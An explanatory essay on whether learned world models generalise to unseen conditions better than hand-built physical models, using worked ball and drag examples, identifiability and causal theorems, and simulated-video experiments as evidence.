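# Do learned world models generalise to unseen conditions better than hand-built physical models?

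## What is being compared, and what counts as an unseen condition

A world model predicts how an environment will change, such as where a ball will land, how a storm will move, or what a robot's camera will show once the gripper closes. A learned world model, or learned model for short, gets its rules of change by fitting a flexible function, usually a neural network, to recorded examples. In a physical model, people write the rules as equations, usually with some constants tuned to data, and a computer steps the equations forward in time. Forecasters and engineers have relied on physical models for decades. Learned models now compete with them in several fields, and some of their builders claim that learned models extract laws that carry over to new settings, and so predict better under conditions absent from their training data.

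The term "world model" is used loosely. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (World Labs, 2026), an essay from a company that builds such systems, criticises the use of the same name for a video generator that produces physically impossible flames and an engine that simulates combustion faithfully. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a narrow sense, which means a learned rule that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, from a broad sense, which means a general-purpose simulator. A comparison with hand-built physical models needs only the narrow sense. The state is a full description of the system at one moment, and an action is whatever an agent does to the system.

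### A thrown ball, predicted two ways

The state of a ball in flight is its position and velocity. A simple physical model divides time into steps of a tenth of a second. At each step it moves the ball by its velocity times 0.1 and subtracts 0.98 metres per second from the upward velocity, because gravity reduces that velocity by 9.8 metres per second every second. Suppose the ball leaves the hand 1 metre above the ground, travelling forwards at 6 metres per second and upwards at 8. One step later the model puts it 0.6 metres forward and 1.8 metres above the ground, rising at 7.02 metres per second. Shorter steps would give a more accurate answer.

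A learned model is trained on recordings of throws. Each example pairs the state at one moment with the state at the next. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its predicted next states are, on average, close to the recorded ones. Nobody supplies the value of gravity, but if the fit is good, the network will reproduce the loss of 0.98 metres per second at each step for throws like those in the recordings. Its prediction for a very different throw depends on how the fitted function happens to continue beyond the data.

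Both models predict a whole flight by rollout, in which the program feeds each predicted state back in as the next input. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses multi-step rollout to distinguish a simulator from a one-step predictor. Rollout is harder than one-step prediction because errors compound. If the learned model gets the change in upward velocity wrong by 0.02 metres per second at each step, an error of two per cent, the position is still right after one step. After fifteen steps, or 1.5 seconds of flight, the velocity is off by 0.3 metres per second and the height by 21 centimetres.

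A learned model can also end up in unseen conditions during a rollout that began well within its training data. It takes its own slightly wrong predictions as inputs, and as the errors grow, these may resemble nothing in that data. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits, then gave it fifty positions and had it generate the next fifty. The errors started small but grew until the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the training inputs taught the network to recover from slightly wrong positions and made the rollouts far more stable.

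Physical models drift too. The best-known example is weather forecasting, where small errors in the starting state grow quickly. Forecasters therefore produce an ensemble, a set of predictions for the same case that together represent the uncertainty. For the ball, simulating a hundred flights with slightly different release speeds would give a patch of possible landing points instead of one. Learned models can also produce ensembles.

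### A difference of degree

A real ball also meets air resistance. The physical model can account for this with a drag term, proportional to the square of the speed, whose coefficient engineers measure or tune. The coefficient stands in for the effect of the airflow around the ball, which the model doesn't compute. Weather and climate models contain many such formulas, called parameterisations, for processes they cannot resolve, such as clouds smaller than a grid cell. Modellers choose the form of each formula and tune its constants against observations. A physical model therefore also has training data, in a sense, and its constants may work less well in conditions unlike those in which they were tuned.

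For some systems, the hand-built model leaves out much of the physics. *TossingBot* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot arm that picks objects out of a bin and throws them into boxes beyond its reach. The paper lists aerodynamics, inertia, friction, bounciness and the distribution of mass among the properties that are hard to estimate. Its purely ballistic controller ignored drag and assumed that an object leaves the gripper at the gripper's own speed, but a screwdriver held by its shaft swings outward and leaves much faster.

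Learned models contain many human choices. *Towards a Physics Foundation Model* (Wiesner, Gray and colleagues, 2025) presents GPhyT, a transformer that predicts fluid flows, shock waves and heat convection. The network estimates only how fast each quantity is changing. A hand-written integration rule, the same one as in the ball example, then uses that rate to calculate the next state. The 1.8 terabytes of training data came from simulations, which are themselves physical models.

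Some design choices that seem neutral build physics into a learned model. Liu and colleagues varied how many past positions their transformer could use. Its internal activity tracked the gravitational force almost perfectly when it could use two, but tracked the dimensions of the ellipse instead when it could use a hundred. The limit of two positions built in a physical assumption, because in Newton's mechanics the next position follows from the last two if the time step is short.

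A hybrid model combines written equations or constraints with fitted components. By this definition, GPhyT is a hybrid, as its developers acknowledge. The labels "learned" and "physical" are still useful if they indicate where most of a model's predictive rule comes from and readers don't treat them as mutually exclusive.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong claim about learned models is that the network has found the physical law governing the system, while a weaker claim is that it predicts better than a hand-built physical model in new conditions, regardless of how it works internally.

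Wiesner and colleagues explicitly make the strong claim that a single model can learn "generalizable physical principles from data alone". They argue that the same snapshot of a fluid can develop differently under different laws, so a network trained on many systems, and given several successive snapshots each time, must infer which dynamics apply. A network that can do this might also handle systems absent from its training, and they report physically plausible predictions for such systems. On familiar systems, its typical one-step error was about a seventh of the next-best model's. But they compared it only with other neural networks, and they concede that none of them could replace a numerical solver.

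Advocates of the weak claim usually begin with how slow it is to learn in the real world. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, notes that a robot has to practise in real time and that a scientific experiment can take months, so agents need somewhere faster to learn. The traditional answer is what Yang calls "brittle, hand-coded simulators". Their images and physics differ from reality, so skills learned in them often fail in the real world. A model fitted to real records could capture effects that the programmers left out. Yang acknowledges, however, that how well such models generalise is poorly understood, and that they may well fail to extrapolate where data are scarce.

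Shang, Tang and colleagues make a second argument, about breadth, in *A Survey of Embodied World Models*. They argue that learned models absorb "universal world priors", general expectations about how things behave, and that these significantly improve performance outside the training distribution (the range and frequency of conditions in the training data). But they mainly compare these models with robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations, and an advantage over imitation is little evidence of how a learned model would fare against a good physical simulator.

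Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, built its driving simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo says this lets it simulate situations its cars never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. The announcement shows examples but reports no measurements of their accuracy. However, events the cars never recorded may appear in Genie 3's training videos. Simulating those events may be very useful to Waymo, but it isn't evidence of how well the model simulates conditions absent from its training data.

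Critics reply that performance depends on what the training data cover. Chu, Liu and colleagues (*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, 2026) tested five architectures, including GPhyT's, on eight simulated physical systems and concluded that the models were "conditional rather than universal generalists". Larger versions did not reliably help, and in a quarter of the comparisons a larger pretrained model did worse than the small one.

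Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test the strong claim in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. Their transformer predicted orbits almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had not seen. But when they trained it further to output the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, so it had predicted the new orbits accurately without learning the law behind them.

A model that tracks forces can also predict less accurately than one that doesn't. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the version that tracked ellipses predicted more accurately than the version that tracked forces, apparently because it was less sensitive to noise. They suspect that the force-based version would predict better in radically unfamiliar cases, but call this speculation. A good forecast is therefore not proof that a network has discovered a law, nor is a force-like pattern inside the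 network proof that it forecasts well.

### Five kinds of unseen condition

In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) expresses how the world changes as a probability, p(next state | state, action, environment). The environment here covers whatever stays fixed during an episode but differs between episodes, such as the layout of a kitchen. The formula is a useful checklist for unseen conditions, because any of its terms can be new, and so can their combination.

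A new place or object sounds like the mildest kind of unseen condition. For example, the thrower picks up a make of ball that was not in the recordings, or a river model has to predict the flow in a valley with no gauge. How hard this is depends on whether the new place or object resembles the old ones in the ways that affect the prediction.

In recombination, every element is familiar and only the combination is new. For example, a model trained on recordings of heavy balls thrown slowly and light balls thrown fast might be tested on a heavy ball thrown fast. Chu and colleagues built their benchmark around this distinction. They graded each case on how much the system changes between frames and how complex its starting pattern is, with five levels of each, giving a grid of 25 cells. Training covered three cells: small changes with simple patterns, medium changes with moderately complex patterns,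 and large changes with complex patterns. Six other cells recombine those levels.

Extrapolation takes a value past the observed range, as when the recorded throws stop at 12 metres per second and the next is at 20. The remaining sixteen cells of the benchmark test extrapolation on one scale or both. Going out of range on the size of the changes raised the error much more than doing so on the starting pattern, and in the worst cells the error reached seven to eight times its level in the training cells. "Out of range" is therefore too vague unless the quantity is named.

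A changed parameter or forcing alters the rule that the model has to predict. A parameter is a constant in the equations, such as the strength of gravity. A forcing is an outside influence, such as wind on the ball or greenhouse gases on the climate. If the ball is thrown on the Moon, its position and velocity at release may exactly match those of a recorded throw on Earth, but its flight will be quite different. A network that receives only position and velocity must predict the same flight for both throws. It can do better only if it also receives the value of gravity, or enough of the flight so far to infer it, and has learned in training to use that information. In a physical model, one changes only the value of gravity, although any tuned constants may then need rechecking.

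The last kind of unseen condition is an intervention, a deliberate change to the system. Passive records show which events tend to follow which, but those patterns may not hold when someone intervenes. Suppose players throw harder whenever they face a headwind, and the recordings leave out the wind. A model fitted to those recordings will underestimate how far a machine can throw at high speed in still air, because the fast throws in its data were made into the wind. Waymo faces the same kind of question when it simulates whether its car could safely have driven on in a situation where it actually yielded. Realistic images don't show whether the simulation's answer is right, because the recorded drive contains only what happened after the car yielded.

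Real cases often mix the kinds. A warmer climate involves a changed forcing, and it also brings temperatures beyond the observed range.

### Better than what?

TossingBot shows why it matters to name the condition. A throwing controller works backwards from a desired landing point to a release speed. Zeng and colleagues compared a ballistic formula, a network pre-trained on the formula's outputs, and a hybrid in which a network corrects the formula. All three used a learned component to choose the grasp. The table gives the percentage of throws that landed in the right box in simulation.

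| Controller | Familiar objects | New objects | Familiar objects, new box positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 56.2 | 35.0 | 26.5 |
| Ballistic formula | 82.6 | 50.0 | 79.6 |
| Hybrid | 88.6 | 66.5 | 87.2 |

Moving the boxes halved the network's success rate but barely changed the formula's, because the equation holds for any distance. New objects lowered the formula's success rate by 33 percentage points and the network's by 21. Which controller appears to generalise better therefore depends on whether the test changes the objects or the box positions. On the real robot, new objects lowered each controller's success rate by less than three points. This may be partly because the real objects were more varied, coming from a collection of more than eighty, while training in simulation used four shapes.

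In the table, "better" can mean either a smaller drop in performance on new objects or more successful throws. The network lost fewer points than the formula on new objects but still landed fewer throws. When a study reports only how much error grows relative to familiar conditions, a model can look better because it was already poor on those conditions. In the benchmark by Chu and colleagues, training on a larger share of complex cases lowered the error on familiar conditions but raised the relative increase in error on unfamiliar ones.

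A fair physical baseline is a model that practitioners would really use, with its usual errors and tuning. TossingBot's simulation had no air resistance, which favoured a formula that ignores it. On the real robot, the formula's success rate with familiar objects fell to 61 per cent, while the hybrid's was 85 per cent. A formula with a tuned drag term might have done better. When a physical solver generates the test cases, as in the benchmark, the same solver with the same settings would score perfectly by construction, so comparing a learned model with it would be pointless.

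The claim that learned models generalise better is neither true nor false until we specify which models are being compared, what data they were fitted to, which conditions count as unseen, and what the models must predict. One testable version is that a network trained on throws below 12 metres per second predicts the landing points of throws between 12 and 20 metres per second more accurately than a ballistic model whose drag coefficient was tuned on the same recordings.

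## Working out what the training data can determine

Suppose air resistance slows a ball by 0.1v + 0.01v² metres per second every second, where v is its speed in metres per second. An engineer who doesn't know this formula measures the deceleration at speeds from 0 to 2 metres per second and fits a straight line through the origin. The best slope is 0.115, and within the measured range the line is never off by more than 0.01. But at 20 metres per second, the line gives a deceleration of 2.3 when the true value is 6.

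A physical model that assumes drag is proportional to speed, with its coefficient tuned on the same measurements, gives the same straight line as the learning algorithm and has the same error. A method that fits a multiple of v plus a multiple of v² recovers both coefficients from perfect measurements and correctly predicts 6, whether a physicist wrote down the two terms or an algorithm picked them from a list. Accurate extrapolation from 2 to 20 metres per second depends on using the correct functional form.

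Noise in real measurements makes the v² term hard to detect at low speed. The term contributes only 0.04 to a total deceleration of 0.24 at 2 metres per second, but 4 to a total of 6 at 20 metres per second. Suppose the engineer takes 100 measurements, spread evenly over the available speeds, each with a typical random error of 0.05. The table shows how well the correct two-term formula performs, with uncertainties of one standard deviation.

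| Highest speed measured (m/s) | Estimated coefficient of v² | Predicted deceleration at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.010 ± 0.011 | 6.0 ± 4.1 |
| 5 | 0.010 ± 0.002 | 6.0 ± 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.0100 ± 0.0004 | 6.0 ± 0.1 |

With measurements up to 2 metres per second, the engineer can't tell whether there is a v² term. The engineer would need 625 times as many of these low-speed measurements to estimate its coefficient as precisely as with measurements up to 10 metres per second. The straight line fitted to the same 100 noisy measurements would predict 2.3, give or take 0.09, but that margin is misleadingly small because it is calculated by assuming the relationship is linear and covers only the noise.

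### Different laws that fit the same data

Even unlimited, noise-free data up to 2 metres per second would not determine the drag at 20 if the engineer assumed nothing about its form, because some functions match the true curve exactly up to 2 and differ from it at higher speeds. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if perfect data of the available kind would determine its value uniquely. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (2026) states more generally that if the class of candidate functions is unrestricted, data from one range of conditions do not determine the dynamics outside it.

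The same paper gives a case in which transfer does work. The ball's acceleration is written as θ × g(state) + h(state), where θ is the strength of gravity. If a network has learned both g and h correctly for some range of states, its predictions there are right for every value of θ, including values absent from training. This follows by substitution, but only because the modeller has already done the hard part of specifying how gravity enters the equation. The network must also get g and h right separately. Throws recorded only on Earth determine only the sum 9.8g + h, so a network could fit them while counting some of the drag as gravity, and its predictions would then be wrong on the Moon. Recordings at two strengths of gravity would separate g from h.

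Recombination raises the same difficulty. A ball of 1 kilogram moving at 2 metres per second has a kinetic energy of 2 joules. A ball of 1.5 kilograms at that speed has 3 joules, and the lighter ball at 4 metres per second has 8. A model that adds the effects of mass and speed can fit these three cases perfectly, and so can a model that multiplies them. For the heavier ball at the higher speed, the first model predicts 9 joules and the second predicts 12, which is correct.

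Theorists have proved that some models can recombine familiar elements correctly, but the proofs depend on assumptions of this kind. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reviews several such guarantees, including one for additive structure, and notes that each holds only for a specific kind of structure. *AnyGoal* (2026) treats additive structure as the favourable case, but too simple for a robot that switches between moving freely and grasping or colliding with things. For such a robot, several ways of dividing its behaviour into regimes and mechanisms can explain the same training data.

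For linear systems, in which each variable changes at a rate given by a weighted sum of the variables and the inputs, it is possible to prove exactly which part of the dynamics an experiment determines. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider, 2026) defines the "visible subspace" as everything the system can reach from its starting state under the available inputs. If the inputs vary enough, one experiment uniquely determines the dynamics inside this subspace, but any dynamics outside it fit the data equally well. For example, if a system has ten variables and a six-dimensional visible subspace, 40 of the model's parameters remain free. A fitting algorithm will still return a value for each of them, often without indicating that other values would fit equally well.

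That theorem assumes exact measurements of every variable. It also relies heavily on the assumption that the system is linear, which means that, within the visible subspace, its response to small movements determines its response to large ones. The drag example shows how badly predictions of large movements from small ones can fail when the system is only approximately linear.

### Bounding the error on new data

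A different approach is to ask how bad a model's errors could be on new data, without asking whether it has found the right law. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result of this kind. It concerns rules that answer a yes-or-no question. The learner has labelled examples from a source domain and wants to answer correctly in a target domain. For every rule in the class that the learner chooses from,

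target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ.

The source error is how often the rule is wrong on the kind of data it was trained on. The divergence, d, measures how much the two sets of inputs differ in ways this class of rules can detect. Any two rules in the class disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and d is twice the largest gap between those fractions over all pairs. This matters because two rules that nearly always agree on the source may disagree often on the target, and the source data are of little use in choosing between them. Estimating d requires only unlabelled inputs and amounts to training a classifier to tell source from target. A version of the bound for finite samples adds a term that shrinks as the number of unlabelled inputs grows.

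The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single rule in the class can achieve. If λ is large, no rule does well in both domains, and we can't expect training on the source alone to produce a good rule for the target. Calculating λ requires correct answers from the target domain, which the learner usually lacks. Ben-David and colleagues therefore assume that some rule works well in both domains.

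The drag problem shows how little the bound guarantees about extrapolation. The task is to predict whether the deceleration exceeds 0.11, and each rule answers yes above some threshold speed. The source speeds run from 0 to 2 metres per second and the target speeds from 10 to 20. A rule with its threshold at 0 and a rule with its threshold at 2 disagree on every source speed and agree on every target speed, so d takes its maximum value of 2. The target error is then bounded only by 1 plus some non-negative amount, which is true of any rule. Yet a learner that found the correct threshold, 1 metre per second, would make no mistakes on the target, so an uninformative bound does not imply that the learner will fail.

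A changed law causes a different problem. If people make the same throws on Earth and on the Moon, the inputs match exactly and d is zero. But a rule that receives only position and velocity makes the same prediction for a given throw in both places. If it predicts whether a ball will travel more than 20 metres, it will be wrong in one of them about any throw that goes that far only on the Moon. The difference between the two places affects only λ, so checking that new inputs resemble the training inputs can't reveal that the law has changed.

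Other measures of error lead to bounds of a somewhat different form. The theorem also assumes independent examples, so it doesn't cover rollouts.

### How networks continue beyond their data

If many functions fit the training data, the training method determines which one the learner ends up with. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied this in ReLU networks, a common type whose units output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive input unchanged. They proved that such a network's predictions approach a straight line along any direction away from the origin. The proof covers two-layer networks in an idealised limit of infinite width and infinitely small training steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the predictions straightened almost as soon as the inputs left the training range.

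Such a network could fit the drag curve up to 2 metres per second, but would then continue in a roughly straight line. If it kept the curve's slope at that point, 0.14, it would predict a deceleration of 2.76 at 20 metres per second. This is closer than the simple line's 2.3 but still less than half the true value. Xu and colleagues found the same kind of failure with quadratic, cosine and square-root targets.

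A ReLU network can extrapolate a linear function correctly if its training data extend in every direction from the origin. In experiments, errors were much larger when some inputs had only taken positive values in training. Ordinary linear regression could extrapolate from such data, but a network can fit a wider range of functions, so it needs more data to determine the right one.

How a network extrapolates depends on its depth and on the function its units compute. Two-layer networks whose units square their input extrapolated quadratic functions well, but four-layer versions did not, because stacking the layers produces higher powers. A designer who picks the right unit and depth has in effect supplied the functional form.

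Graph networks, which treat objects as nodes and add up learned effects between them, had a better record on physical systems. To find out why, Xu and colleagues trained graph networks to predict the velocities of bodies attracting one another by gravity. When the input was each body's mass, position and velocity, the networks extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances. They extrapolated better when the researchers added a quantity for each pair of bodies: the mass of the attracting body divided by the square of the distance, pointing towards that body. This is Newton's law of gravity without the constant. It can be calculated from the masses and positions, so it added no new information, but it left the network only linear steps to learn.

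Xu and colleagues suggest that, in general, a network extrapolates well when its architecture or inputs already contain the nonlinear part of the problem. They proved this only for the simple task of finding the largest number of connections that any node in a graph has. Their theorems don't cover transformers, so how transformers extrapolate is a separate question.

### Predicting outcomes that nobody recorded

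Some systems can settle into more than one long-run behaviour. For example, a marble rolling with friction along a track with two dips ends up in one of them. The starting positions and velocities that lead to a given dip are that dip's basin of attraction. If every recording ends in the left dip, can a model trained on them predict that other marbles will come to rest in the right one?

Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, proved that what the training data can determine depends on what is already built into the model. They first considered methods that assemble an equation from a list of candidate terms. If the list contains the right terms, a single trajectory is usually enough to determine the whole system, including basins the trajectory never enters. The exceptions are trajectories along certain curves. For example,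 if all the data lie on the circle x² + y² = 1, then x² + y² − 1 is zero at every data point, and adding any multiple of it to the equation leaves the fit unchanged.

These methods depend on having the right terms in their list. Göring and colleagues tested them on the Duffing oscillator, which behaves much like the marble. When the list lacked the cubic term in the true equation, the fitted equation was at best correct only near the data. A very long list doesn't solve the problem, because too many equations then fit the data.

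They proved that if a black-box model can represent any smooth dynamics, infinitely many versions of it reproduce the observed basin perfectly but are wrong elsewhere by at least some fixed amount. They also trained three widely used methods on four Duffing trajectories from one basin, fifty times each, and all three failed to generalise properly to the other basin. More data from the same basin didn't help, but data from both basins quickly did.

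The networks could represent both basins. Göring and colleagues took twenty that already represented both and continued training them on data from only one. Errors in the other basin rose about twentyfold, while errors in the training basin barely changed. Nothing in the remaining data penalised the networks for losing what they had learned about the other basin.

However, even when bad models provably fit the data, a training method won't necessarily end up with one. In *Learning Beyond Experience*, Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025) obtained much better results with reservoir computers. A reservoir computer is a recurrent network (one whose activity feeds back into itself) with fixed random connections. Training adjusts only the output layer, using a form of linear regression.

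They trained a reservoir of just 75 units on ten Duffing trajectories, all from one basin. In each test, the reservoir received the first ten observations of a new trajectory and predicted the rest. It correctly predicted the existence and location of a second resting point, and made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the basins. When the training trajectories started from a wide enough range of positions and velocities, reservoirs trained on one basin did as well as those trained on both.

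They failed when the range was narrow. In one such case, the reservoir placed the second resting point at about 1.1 instead of 3.2. The range may matter because a marble that starts with enough energy rolls through both dips several times before it settles, so a recording that ends in the left dip can contain plenty of motion through the right one. The training data may therefore have included many of the positions and speeds that lead to an outcome it didn't contain. Accuracy also fell when test trajectories started further out than any in training, regardless of which basins the training data covered.

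A harder test used a pendulum swinging above three magnets, where tiny differences in how it starts can change which magnet it ends up over. A larger reservoir, trained only on swings that all ended over the same magnet, predicted the right magnet 67 per cent of the time. Guessing the magnet nearest to the pendulum at the end of the initial observations was right 47 per cent of the time.

These results are good evidence that black-box models can sometimes predict conditions absent from their training data. The results don't overturn the theorem, and Norton and colleagues agree that learning from part of a system requires some inductive bias, a built-in preference among the functions that fit. They suspect that the regression provides this bias by favouring small weights, but they have no proof. They also didn't compare the reservoirs with a physical model. Both test systems came from known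 equations, so a simulator using those equations would have had an obvious advantage. The method is most interesting for systems whose equations nobody knows, but for those systems it is harder to tell in advance whether a preference for simple solutions will be suitable.

### Predicting the effects of actions

Recordings of people or robots at work can also leave the effect of an action undetermined, because the actions in them depend on the situation. Suppose a driver always steers back by half the car's distance from the centre of the lane, so that a car 40 centimetres out moves to 20 and then to 10. In one model, steering moves the car by the intended amount, and without steering it stays where it is. In another, steering has no effect and the car drifts halfway back on its own. Both models fit every recording perfectly. If the driver lets go of the wheel at 40 centimetres, the first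 model predicts that the car will stay there and the second that it will drift to 20.

Any departure from the driver's habit would distinguish the two models, but small departures do so only weakly. Let σ measure how much the action varies once the state is known, from 0 (the state fully determines the action) to 1. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* that a model's squared error on freely varied actions can be 1/σ² times its squared error on the recorded behaviour, or 100 times when σ is 0.1. When σ is 0, no amount of data can determine what other actions would do.

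The factor describes a model that training could produce but does not have to. The theory also assumes linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and observations from which one can recover the full state. In simulations with four kinds of distorted observation, Zhang and colleagues saw the predicted pattern. With σ at zero, the learned models predicted the results of habitual actions accurately and those of other actions badly. More variation in the actions improved the models and the plans computed with them.

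*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) examines whether a network can recover the true state of a system from observations. For a simulated robot arm, the network could do so when random movements covered the range of states evenly, but not when the arm was pursuing goals, because it then stayed in a small part of that range. Demonstrations by a skilled operator may therefore be poor training data for predicting what would happen if the operator did something else.

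Training data with varied actions still don't show what would happen if someone changed some other part of the system. Suppose a barometer reads low on half of all days, half of all days are stormy, and the two agree 90 per cent of the time. A model in which low readings cause storms fits these figures, and so does a model in which stormy weather lowers the reading. If someone pushes the needle down by hand, the first model predicts a 90 per cent chance of a storm and the second predicts 50 per cent. The causal hierarchy theorem shows that passive observations are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions.

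### What robust behaviour implies about a model

A theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) seems to support the case for learned world models. It shows that if an agent's decisions, such as forecasts or diagnoses, stay close to optimal under a large set of changes to its environment, the agent must have learned an approximate causal model. A causal model describes which variables influence which, and how strongly. An accurate one can be used to calculate the result of any intervention. The closer the agent's decisions are to optimal, the more accurate its model must be.

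The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions. For example, suppose an agent issues a flood warning whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 20 per cent, and floods never occur on days when a dam holds back its water. The dam operator announces that water will be released on a certain share of days, without saying which. If the agent starts issuing warnings once that share passes 50 per cent, a release must cause a flood 40 per cent of the time, since half of 40 is 20. An agent that switched at the right point must already have had this information in some form. Richens and Everitt show that enough of these tests reveal the whole network of causes that affect the agent's objective.

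The assumptions are demanding. The agent must cope with every change that resets or shifts the value of any variable in the environment, and with every random mixture of such changes. It must also know which change has occurred. Its decision must not affect the environment, which rules out most robots, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases. A few finely balanced environments are exceptions to the result. An agent that copes with fewer changes may have learned only part of the causal structure.

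More importantly, the theorem assumes that the agent is already robust; it doesn't show that training produces such an agent. In the barometer example, a learner that sees only the daily records can't determine the direction of influence, however long it trains, so it has no guarantee of making good decisions after someone moves the needle. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that although training across many environments rewards an agent for learning a causal model, the agent can't learn that model or generalise if the data don't identify it. Anyone who claims that a learned simulator will be reliable under every intervention is therefore also claiming that its training data and built-in assumptions were together enough to identify the causes.

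A later theorem concerns new goals instead of new environments. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a model of how its environment responds to actions. The paper also bounds the error of the model that one can extract from the agent's choices. For example, if the agent succeeds at 51-step goals at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent, the extracted probability of an event that happens half the time is off by at most about 0.1. An agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action need not contain such a model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments that they can't fully observe.

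The same bound is very loose for rare events. If an event has a probability of one in a thousand, the bound allows an error almost seven times as large as that probability. An agent can therefore be highly capable at ordinary goals and still have learned little about the rare transitions that matter most in a flood or a severe storm.

An agent that succeeds at new goals may still fail in new environments. Richens and colleagues show that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge. To plan in a familiar environment, an agent only needs to know what each action leads to. If two things always change together, the agent doesn't need to know which causes the other until someone intervenes on one of them.

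## Testing for a physical law in simulated mechanics and video

When several rules fit the training data, only an experiment can show which one a network has learned. In a synthetic test, the experimenter writes the law, generates examples with a simulator and decides which ones the network trains on. The simulator supplies the correct answer for every withheld case. A network that has learned the law should predict the withheld cases about as well as the training cases. A network whose error jumps at the edge of the training range has probably learned a narrower rule.

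### Choosing what to withhold

In a simple test, each video shows a ball sliding across the screen at constant speed. The ball's radius and speed vary between videos, and the experimenter sets a training range for each, such as speeds from 1 to 4. The experimenter withholds a few scattered values within that range to check that the network can handle familiar conditions. Removing all speeds from 2 to 3, for example, tests whether the network can interpolate across a gap, and speeds above 4 test extrapolation. To test recombination, the experimenter withholds some pairings of radius and speed. Changing one quantity at a time shows which one causes the errors.

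The network's input must contain enough information to determine the answer. For example, one frame doesn't show a ball's speed, but three do. The experimenter also needs to know the measurement error, and can find this by running the measuring program on correct videos. Even a perfect network would appear to have this much error.

Withheld cases can still leak into training. A network already trained on internet videos may have seen something similar, and mirroring videos to get more training data can add motions that the experimenter meant to withhold. Text prompts can also give away the answer. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple in a generated video may fall only because the prompt described it falling. *PhyWorldBench*, a benchmark for video generators, includes prompts for physically impossible events to test whether a generator can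 follow text that contradicts ordinary physics.

A network may also pass by taking a shortcut. Vafa and colleagues faced this problem when testing whether networks trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello keep track of the board. In randomly chosen games, two lists that led to the same board nearly always contained the same moves in a different order, so a network could have passed by comparing the lists, without working out the board. To rule this out, they used only openings that were all reorderings of one another.

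### More data and larger networks

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran tests of this kind in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* to find out whether video generators discover physical laws when given enough data and parameters. They used diffusion models, which produce a video by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They trained the part that predicts motion from scratch so that no knowledge from earlier training could leak into the tests.

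A two-dimensional simulator produced videos of three motions: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding head-on without losing energy, and a ball launched sideways and falling under gravity. The network received the first three of 32 frames and generated the rest. In training, the balls had radii from 0.7 to 1.5 and speeds from 1 to 4, in the simulator's units. Tests outside these ranges changed the radius, the speed or both, with balls smaller or larger than those in training and speeds below 0.8 or from 4.5 to 6. A program then located the balls in the generated frames and calculated the error in their speeds.

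Within the training range, the predictions were almost perfect. For motion at constant speed, a network with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos, had an average error of 0.012, barely above the measuring program's error of 0.010. Outside the range, its error was 0.427, more than 35 times as large.

Scaling up helped only within the range, where the error fell from 0.022 for the smallest network with 30,000 videos to 0.012 for the 310-million-parameter network with 3 million. Outside the range, a medium-sized network had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A network with 456 million parameters did no better. Errors for the colliding and falling balls were also about ten times as large outside the range, and scaling did not reliably reduce them.

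A hand-written rule that measures the ball's speed in the first three frames and keeps it constant should work about as well at speed 6 as at speed 3, because its author already knew the law.

Kang and colleagues also started from Stable Video Diffusion, a 2023 generator already trained on internet videos. After further training on the constant-speed videos, its errors were 0.05 within the training range and 0.91 outside it, compared with 0.01 and 0.36 for a network trained from scratch. They attribute the larger errors to the large difference between internet videos and their plain simulated scenes. This result comes from one older generator, so it is weak evidence about those of 2026.

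The networks did much better at filling gaps in the training data. When the training speeds covered only 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4, the speeds of balls in between drifted towards one of the two trained ranges. With a narrower gap, the network got most of the missing speeds right. Adding a few speeds in the middle of a wide gap also helped, even though the total number of videos stayed the same. For collisions, Kang and colleagues removed square blocks of speed combinations from the training data. Errors stayed close to normal if training cases surrounded the missing block, but were large if the block lay at the outer edge.

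To study recombination, the researchers used PHYRE, a simulator in which objects such as balls, bars and jars fall and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, which gives 70 possible combinations. The researchers kept ten combinations for testing and trained networks on 6, 30 or 60 of the others. Ten people then judged whether the generated videos looked physically possible. The table gives the percentage of videos that these judges rated abnormal.

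| Combinations in training | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 67 |
| 30 | 3 | 18 |
| 60 | 2 | 10 |

The six combinations in the smallest training set showed every type of object interacting with every other type, but two thirds of the network's videos of new combinations still looked wrong. Kang and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than the number of videos. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two, because each combination came with 100,000 videos, so the total rose with the variety. But the network trained on six combinations did well on those six, so it had enough examples of them. The size of the network also mattered, as 24 per cent of the videos from a smaller network trained on all 60 combinations were abnormal.

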